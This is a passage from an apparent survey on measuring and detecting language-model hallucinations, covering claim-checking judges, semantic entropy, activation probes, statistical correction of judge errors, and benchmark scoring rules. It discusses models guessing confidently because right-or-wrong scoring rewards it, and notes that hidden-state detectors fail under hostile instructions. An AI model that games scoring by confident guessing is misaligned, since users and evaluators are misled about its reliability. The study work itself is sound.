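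SAFE, released with the LongFact benchmark in 2024, checks such claims with Google. A language model writes five search queries for each claim, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE retrieves only the short snippets on the results page. Snippets are enough to confirm where Curie was born, but often not what a physics paper found, because the evidence may be in a table on page nine. SAFE may then mark a true claim as unsupported, or accept a false one because a snippet uses similar words.

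Checking claims one at a time is also slow. A single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches, according to *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025).

### Reading the cited document

For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues built a judge that downloads the sources. It works in five steps.

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer, each with its citation. It skips hedged statements and works that the answer lists without saying what they contain.
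2. For each claim, a model writes a search query, which returns five candidate sources. If these aren't enough to settle the matter, it writes a better query, up to five in total.
3. After each search, the software downloads the most promising sources in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. It cuts the texts into blocks and uses embeddings to pick those closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
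5. GPT-5-mini compares the claim with these passages and gives two verdicts, one on whether the reference is real and correctly described, the other on whether the source supports the content. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web by itself takes over.

A claim has to pass on both points. It fails if the source supports only part of it or if the citation has even one wrong detail. A page that the judge can't open for technical reasons doesn't count against the target. The judge evaluates each programming answer as a whole because a function that looks invented in isolation may be defined a few lines earlier in the answer.

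In the first step, the judge extracts only claims that carry a citation, so a false statement without one doesn't count toward the rate. The target is instructed to cite its sources, but a model that follows this instruction less faithfully could look better than it is.

Fan and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of the two annotators mentioned earlier, postgraduate students who spent about ten hours on ten answers to research questions. The table also shows how often three automatic judges agreed with the students' consensus.

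| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on content, the harder question, at about a third of the cost of OpenAI's model. In half of the cases where it was right on content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim, which supports the argument for reading whole documents. But in a sample of about 120 claims, the gap between 87.9% and 81.8% is only about seven claims. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly six points, or more if claims from the same answer tend to be judged correctly or incorrectly together.

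The percentages also aren't corrected for chance, so a judge that flagged everything would score 85% if 85% of the claims were hallucinated. Correcting a hallucination rate requires knowing separately how often the judge catches a hallucinated claim and how often it passes a sound one. Fan and colleagues don't report these figures.

The judge sometimes rejected sound claims and sometimes accepted unsupported ones. It rejected a real physics article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It also rejected a fair paraphrase of a psychology book because the claim added sample questions for physics students that weren't in the book. In a second check, on 100 legal claims, a person agreed with 94% of the judge's verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. In this check, the judge wrongly accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited court opinion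 doesn't state. The person knew the judge's verdict on each claim, which may have raised the agreement.

### Asking the model again

All of these methods need outside evidence, which a chatbot may not have time to gather before it replies. Some detectors therefore look for signs of hallucination in the model's own behavior.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it gets the same question several times. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The software draws *K* answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each entails the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, then

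*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

Suppose a model gives someone's birthday ten times. If all ten dates are the same, *H* is 0. If five answers say March 7, three say June 15 and two say September 30, *H* is 1.03 with natural logarithms. Ten different dates give the maximum, 2.30. Answers are clustered by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, whereas a measure based on the words would count the difference as uncertainty.

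High semantic entropy means that the model's answers differ in meaning, which is common when it is guessing. But correct answers can also differ, because a question such as "Name a river in France" has many of them. Low entropy is more misleading, because a model that has learned a wrong date from its training text may give that date every time, and the answer will then be rated as safe. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) reports the same weakness in SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares repeated answers.

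In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as consistent if a model gave it with the same meaning in 15 random samples and in its single most likely answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for today's much stronger models, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that repeating the question can't expose.

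Tan and colleagues then measured how well detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
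| Activation detector, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Activation detector, other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on the consistent errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary between samples. Activation detectors don't compare samples, so their drop in performance is more informative. It suggests that an error the model always makes also resembles a correct answer inside the model.

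Developers can combine repeated answers with token probabilities, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) does, but errors that the model repeats confidently are still hard to find. Tong, Bai and colleagues conclude in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) that no single kind of detector works best everywhere. Measures of uncertainty work well for answers that change from run to run, and detecting wrong knowledge requires outside evidence. For a third kind of error, in which a familiar association overrides a fact that the model knows, they delete the most influential keyword from the question and measure how the model's preference between the candidate answers changes. This method reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about pairs of similar scientists.

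### Detectors that use internal states

On the way to each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation detector is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the model is hallucinating. The simplest version of the one built by Obeso and colleagues computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of activations for one token at a late stage of the computation, **w** and *b* are weights learned from labeled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer and can flag an invented name as soon as it appears.

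To get labeled examples, Obeso and colleagues asked models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and labeled it as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person may be labeled hallucinated.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple detector reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also adjusts the language model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that flags 10% of the non-hallucinated entities, the adjusted version caught about 72% of the hallucinated ones. The share of flags that are correct depends on how often the model hallucinates. If 5% of its entities were hallucinated, only about one flag in four would be correct.

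Obeso and colleagues also had the detector stop an answer and abstain whenever the score got too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They don't yet consider the method reliable enough for real products.

The detector also looks for invented entities rather than false relations between real ones. "Albert Einstein discovered penicillin" names a real person and a real drug, so it contains no invented entity to flag. The detector may still catch some errors like this, since it did fairly well on mathematics problems, which contain few entities of this kind.

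Outsiders can't inspect the activations of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 or Claude, but they can run its answer through an open model and use that model's activations. Among the five open models that Obeso and colleagues tested, a detector's AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text.

### Detectors on new kinds of data

Many published detector scores come from datasets that supply the answers instead of having the model write them. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six popular datasets and found that four put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector can then score well by picking up differences in wording. On HaluEval, one of the four, a crude comparison of the two texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. The paper's own activation detector scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers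 freely.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B. On HaluBench, which uses freely written answers, their detector and a much simpler one from 2023 both reached 0.91. A crude text comparison still reached 0.77, so the wording of the answers may explain part of that result. On RAGTruth, where experts checked answers based on retrieved documents, most methods did no better than chance. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their detailed results include one at 0.39 and one at 0.78. The method that scored 0.78 measures how much a model's activations vary over ten answers, and it is worth examining further.

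Their detector also transferred badly. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 there and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers a possible reason: hallucination shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction within one dataset, but the directions for different datasets are almost unrelated. Their average similarity is about 0.12, where 1 means identical. Different kinds of hallucination, such as misreading a document and guessing a birthday, may shift the activations in different directions.

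Other detectors held up better on data they weren't trained on. The detector in *DRIFT* (2026), which shares only its name with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's, mostly kept an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 when trained on one of four datasets and tested on another. Tan and colleagues' detectors also carried over well between science questions and trivia, except on consistent errors. Obeso and colleagues' detector, trained on general questions, did equally well on medical ones. But when it was trained only on short answers, its AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than that of a detector trained on long answers.

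A detector probably transfers between tasks of the same form, such as two sets of short questions, and fails when the form changes, for example from trivia to retrieved documents. Deliberate interference can also break it. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested detectors of faulty software commands. One detector's score fell to 0.43 under hostile instructions, while simple measures of uncertainty stayed above 0.7. Anyone who adopts a detector should therefore test it on labeled answers from their own application, whatever its published score.

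### How a judge's errors distort the rate

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers, and a judge is right 88% of the time on both hallucinated and sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are hallucinated, and the judge flags 44 of them. It also wrongly flags 114 of the 950 sound answers (12%). The measured hallucination rate is therefore 15.8% (158 answers), more than three times the true rate.

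Two numbers describe such a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If *p* is the true rate, then

measured rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

The table applies this to the same judge at other true rates.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
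| 1% | 12.8% | 7% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 28% |
| 20% | 27.2% | 65% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 88% |
| 80% | 72.8% | 97% |

The judge overestimates low hallucination rates and underestimates high ones, which makes models look more alike than they are. A model that hallucinates in 1% of its answers seems only slightly better than one that does so in 5%. As models improve, false alarms may make up most of the answers the judge flags, even if it was accurate enough for earlier models.

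If the tester knows both numbers, the equation can be solved for *p*:

*p* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.158 + 0.88 − 1) / 0.76 = 0.05, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from answers that both people and the judge have labeled.

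The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The human labels must also be right. The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on the labeled answers as on the answers being measured, although the share of hallucinations may differ between the two sets.

The condition about equal error rates is the easiest to violate. To check their labels, Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If the same procedure labeled 25% of a model's entities as hallucinated, the formula would put the true figure at 14%. But inserted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own, and Wikipedia's subjects are easier to confirm than obscure ones, so the 14% could also be wrong.

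A measured hallucination rate also limits how many false alarms the judge can have produced. Vectara's best model had a measured rate of 3.3%, so HHEM can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3.3% of that model's sound summaries. This limit doesn't show how many hallucinations HHEM missed. If a measured rate is lower than the judge's estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. Unless this is due to chance, the labeled answers were not representative.

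Even when the conditions hold, the correction adds uncertainty because the tester has only estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the model in the example, and the judge scores an unlimited number. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected rate of 5% a margin of error of about six points either way. Counting the hallucinations in the 200 labeled answers, without using the judge, gives a margin of about three points. For a judge with 88% sensitivity and specificity, the correction is more precise than plain counting only when the true rate lies between about 24% and 76%, so a team with a good model and a mediocre judge is often better off counting hallucinations in the 200 answers.

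A tester can also combine human labels with a judge's verdicts. In prediction-powered inference, the tester starts with the hallucination rate among the human-labeled answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate for the full set and its rate for the labeled answers. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so a bad judge does little harm to the estimate.

### Judges that treat models differently

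A judge's error rates also depend on which model's answers it is judging. For instance, HalluHard's judge sometimes rejects accurate paraphrases, so it may wrongly reject more answers from a model that paraphrases freely than from one that copies its source's wording.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased that gap to 33 points, with a margin of error that excluded a tie. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, got the order right but overstated Gemma's lead at about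 15 points. Fiedler recommends that published comparisons include the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and that their conclusions be weakened if these rates differ between models.

A judge that relies on its own memory may share the target's mistakes. If both models learned that Edison invented the light bulb, the judge will accept that claim. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B always gave the same wrong answer and found that Llama 3.1 70B also gave that answer every time on only 9.6% of them. This figure covers one pair of models and probably understates the problem, because a judge may accept a wrong answer that it would not have given itself.

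Using a second model still helps detection. Tan and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B's answers through other models and trained detectors on those models' activations. On consistent errors in science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.825 with Qwen 2.5 7B's own activations to 0.874 with Llama 3.1 70B's. It was 0.869 with Qwen 2.5 72B's, so the second model's size mattered more than its family in this test.

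A judge that consults documents depends less on memory, but it can accept errors that the documents contain. A judge that only checked whether the linked pages supported a claim would have passed the Gemini model's story about King Charles, which rested on fake news articles. Because the judge approves answers with such errors, auditors need to read a random sample of the approved answers as well as the flagged ones.

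## What a hallucination rate measures

Even if a judge makes no mistakes, the same verdicts can give very different hallucination rates, depending on what the tester divides the errors by. Kalai and colleagues published an example in 2025, comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%.

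| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers per question) | 22% | 24% |
| Errors per question | 26% | 75% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Errors per non-correct answer | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

Errors per question show how often someone asking such questions will get a false answer. Errors per attempted answer show how far to trust an answer the model gives. Errors per non-correct response show how often the model makes a false claim, rather than abstaining, when it doesn't give the right answer. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, these rates are 26%, 54% and 33% respectively, and a developer could truthfully report any of them. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

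These measures respond differently when a model abstains more. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini withheld half of its answers at random. It would get 11% of the questions right, and its errors per question would fall from 26% to 13%. Its errors per non-correct answer would fall from 33% to 15%, but its errors per attempted answer would stay at 54%. This last rate falls only if the model withholds a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. A model can still lower it by answering only the easiest questions, so readers also need to know what share of the questions it attempted.

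### Errors per claim and per response

With long answers, a tester can count false claims or responses that contain at least one. If each claim has a probability *q* of being false, independently of the others, then a response with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 2% and 30 claims per response, this comes to 45%, so a company could advertise a hallucination rate of 2% even though nearly half of its model's answers contain a false claim.

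Errors aren't independent, since one mistake often leads to another. At the same 2% per claim, the share of responses with an error could be as low as 2%, if the false claims filled whole responses, or as high as 60%, if no response had more than one. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the errors cluster.

The choice of unit also affects which style of answer scores best. An answer with 3 false claims out of 10 has an error rate of 30%. If the model adds 20 obviously true claims, the rate drops to 10%, though the answer still contains three false ones. Counting by response favors short answers, because they contain fewer claims that could be false. It also ignores how many errors a response contains, as Vectara's leaderboard does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for open-ended answers.

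### AA-Omniscience's two scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports both a hallucination rate and a score that balances right answers against wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark behind both measures. The benchmark began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search the web and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

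A grading model sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). "Partially correct" means accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the answer is 24.8. A model that says it doesn't know and then suggests two possible names gets "not attempted". The two scores are

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

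The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of non-correct answers that are wrong, as in the last row of the SimpleQA table.

A model that never answers has *c* = *i* = 0, so it scores 0 on both the hallucination rate and the index. That is a perfect hallucination rate but only the middle of the index's scale. Even so, the model would have ranked fourth of 37 on the index in 2025, because only three of the 36 tested models scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no real model came close to never answering, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. In 2026, the results page for the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model answered any questions correctly.

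A model can also answer far more questions correctly than another and still have a higher hallucination rate. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions (0.26 × 84%). In 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right with an index of 43, so it was wrong on about 24% (67 − 43). The hallucination rate divides these wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't get right, which were 84% of the total for Haiku but only 33% for Fable, so Fable's rate was about 73%.

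The rate can also rise because a newer model guesses more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points on the index over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 must therefore also have got more questions right. For example, if Opus 4.8 had answered half of the questions correctly, Opus 5 would have answered about 59% correctly, and wrong answers would have risen only from 18% to 20% of all questions.

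Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results from late 2026, after a revision made the test harder. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The table entries marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published figures using the two formulas.

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
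|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 46 | at most 48% | at most 4% | 4% |

Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon's top score of 54 mainly reflects how much it doesn't know, since it lost most of its points by abstaining and gave a wrong answer to only about one question in twenty. The article instead took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

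### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining causes hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors, and that the usual way of scoring models then discourages developers from removing them.

For the first step, they compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If |*V*| is the number of valid statements, then

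error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements that it would accept and how often the training distribution produces those statements. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

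The proof covers the two possible mistakes on the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test, and generates it with that probability. If the model rejects valid statements, calibration requires it to give all the statements it rejects about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid ones account for little of this total, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so most of the rest must go to errors.

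The formula's lower bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, has to name a date, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. Since the true date makes up half of the test, the model's error rate on the test is 1/2. With |*V*| = 1, |*E*| = 364 and δ = 0, the formula then implies that the model generates a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, of the time. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

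The same reasoning leads to the rule about birthdays that appear only once in the training text. That rule is an approximation. If *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that appear only once, and every question has at least *m* wrong answers, then with 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For *s* = 20%, *m* = 364 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18% with a training set of 100 million examples, and at least about 8% with one million. The rate weights each question by how often people ask it, so a question about Einstein's birthday counts for more than one about a stranger's.

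Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in the current version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship. They also note that it fits invented references poorly. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so few should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the formula, which gives only a minimum, but something else must cause those errors. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

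The second step concerns post-training, which could teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. So a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, and a fair answer with some hallucinations might get a 5 or 6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the automatic scores developers use in training, which can favor long, confident answers over accurate ones.

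### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model with a probability *q* of being right can expect

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

points from answering. This is positive only if *q* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solves for the penalty:

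*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) A tester can get the same effect by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error.

A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order of the two models in the SimpleQA example. With no penalty, o4-mini leads 24 to 22. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads −4 to −51, but a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and beat both.

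The AA-Omniscience index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and its ranking also depends on the size of that penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point. Gemini 4 Carbon would then score about 56 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 57, a tie within rounding. With a penalty of three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. A hospital, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, could therefore reasonably choose a different model from a quiz team.

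Because different uses call for different penalties, Kalai and colleagues want the question itself to state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models and a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores per question without and with this safeguard.

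| Model | No penalty, none mentioned | Penalty of 1, not mentioned | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no penalty, the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1, it raised every score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, because the models abstained more. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

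The models didn't adjust enough, though. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

GPT-5-mini responded much more strongly to the instructions. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that there was no penalty for errors and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its errors per question nearly quadrupled, although its knowledge hadn't changed. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. A published hallucination rate therefore depends partly on the prompt, and it means little unless the tester also publishes the instructions.

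Some benchmarks instead report calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues warn against reading it as a hallucination rate, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

The best-known proof, by Xu and colleagues (2024), uses a diagonal argument, a technique from mathematical logic. They number all possible language models *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃, … and all questions *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …, then imagine a world in which the right answer to question *xₙ* differs from the answers of the first *n* models. In that world, *M*₅ is wrong about *x*₅ and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onward.

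The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on everyday use. It constructs the truth to contradict the models, and it gives no rate for questions people actually ask. It also counts every reply other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier form of the rule about one-off facts for calibrated pretrained models. Their result is more informative than the diagonal argument because it concerns ordinary facts and gives a number. But their setting included only statements, not questions, and the model had no option to abstain.

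Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining, since later training can teach a model to abstain. Their formula allows for this through δ, which concerns how closely a model's probabilities follow its training text. Suppose the training text always gives a person's birthday, but the model always says "I don't know". The model makes no errors, and δ is 1, its highest possible value, so the formula no longer implies any errors. A model that avoids hallucination has to stop imitating its training text. It can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense that its confidence matches its success, because δ does not measure that.

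This reply shows that a model can avoid false statements, but not that it can remain useful while doing so. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and others showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In practice, a developer must weigh the right answers lost against the errors avoided. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 17 fewer wrong ones. For most purposes that is a good exchange, although the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides caution.

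### Is scoring really to blame?

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish that this scoring is why models still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues show that most benchmarks reward guessing and that a safeguard against errors lowers accuracy. They don't train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare the results. They also write in their 2025 announcement that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers choose their own training rewards and don't have to reward guessing because a public leaderboard does.

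The large differences between models count against the strongest version of the diagnosis. In 2025, when almost every major benchmark ignored abstention, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at its high setting. Developers evidently could make different choices under the same public incentives. But the progress since then fits the broader claim that incentives matter. By July 2026, Artificial Analysis was including factual accuracy in its overall intelligence ranking, the sort of change Kalai and colleagues had asked for. Nobody has shown that this change caused the lower rates of Google's latest models.

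A penalty also works only if the model has some sign that it may be wrong. In experiments with repeated questions, Tan and colleagues found many wrong answers that a model gives every time. If the model is 95% confident in such an answer, even a penalty of 9 points won't make abstaining look better. Right-or-wrong scoring may explain why models guess when they are unsure, but not why they are sometimes confident in a false answer.

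Not every task calls for a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding one to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), treats coding differently, because an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can run a proposed repair and discard it if it fails, whereas a reader often can't check an invented date. The case for a penalty is therefore strongest where errors are hard to notice.

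Kalai and colleagues raise another difficulty with open rubrics. Real users seldom say how confident they want an assistant to be, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. To check for this, testers should include some questions without a stated penalty. They would then have to decide how serious each error is, since a wrong weight limit for an elevator matters more than a wrongly expanded acronym.

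### From a probe error rate to prevalence

These rates measure prevalence only if the questions resemble those in ordinary use. AA-Omniscience's software tests its questions on models from several leading developers and uses the results to keep the set difficult. Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons of models may not hold for other uses or for questions of a different difficulty. Users of a model that is wrong on 22% of these questions may see errors far less often, or more often if they ask about recent events or long documents.

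If *w*(*x*) is the share of all use made up by question *x*, and *r*(*x*) is the probability that the model hallucinates on it, then

prevalence = Σ *w*(*x*) × *r*(*x*).

A benchmark replaces *w*(*x*) with its own weights, usually the same for every question. A question that users ask once a year then counts as much as one they ask every minute.

The most direct way to estimate prevalence is to have people judge answers drawn at random from real use. If 12 of 400 answers contain a hallucination, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If a tester finds none in 300, the prevalence could still be as high as 1%. Conversations that users have reported as wrong can't be used to estimate prevalence, however many there are, because they were selected for their errors.

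Random sampling is inefficient for studying rare kinds of question. A tester can instead test each kind separately and weight the results by how often users ask it. Suppose the library from the earlier example tests its chatbot on three kinds of question, with 200 questions of each kind, and knows from its logs how common each kind is.

| Kind of question | Share of use | Hallucinated answers | Rate |
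|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and services | 70% | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Loans and fines | 25% | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Local history | 5% | 80 of 200 | 40% |

The chatbot hallucinated in 94 of 600 answers, which is 15.7%. But most of those errors came from local history, which few users ask about. Weighting by use gives

0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.65%.

If *wₖ* is the share of use for each kind of question, *rₖ* its hallucination rate and *nₖ* the number of questions tested, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

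estimate ± 1.96 × √(Σ *wₖ*² *rₖ*(1 − *rₖ*)/*nₖ*).

Here the margin is 1.6 points either way, so the prevalence is probably between about 3.1% and 6.2%. The 15.7% from the unweighted test is well outside that range. Nearly three-quarters of the estimate's variance comes from questions about opening hours, because they carry so much weight. To narrow the interval, the library should test more of these questions, even though the chatbot rarely gets them wrong.

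The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, and the judge's errors would have to be corrected separately. It also assumes that the tested questions of each kind resemble the ones users ask. If the librarian wrote the history questions to make the chatbot hallucinate, and its hallucination rate on ordinary history questions is only 10%, the prevalence is about 3.2%. Weighting can't reveal this because it changes only how much each kind of question counts.

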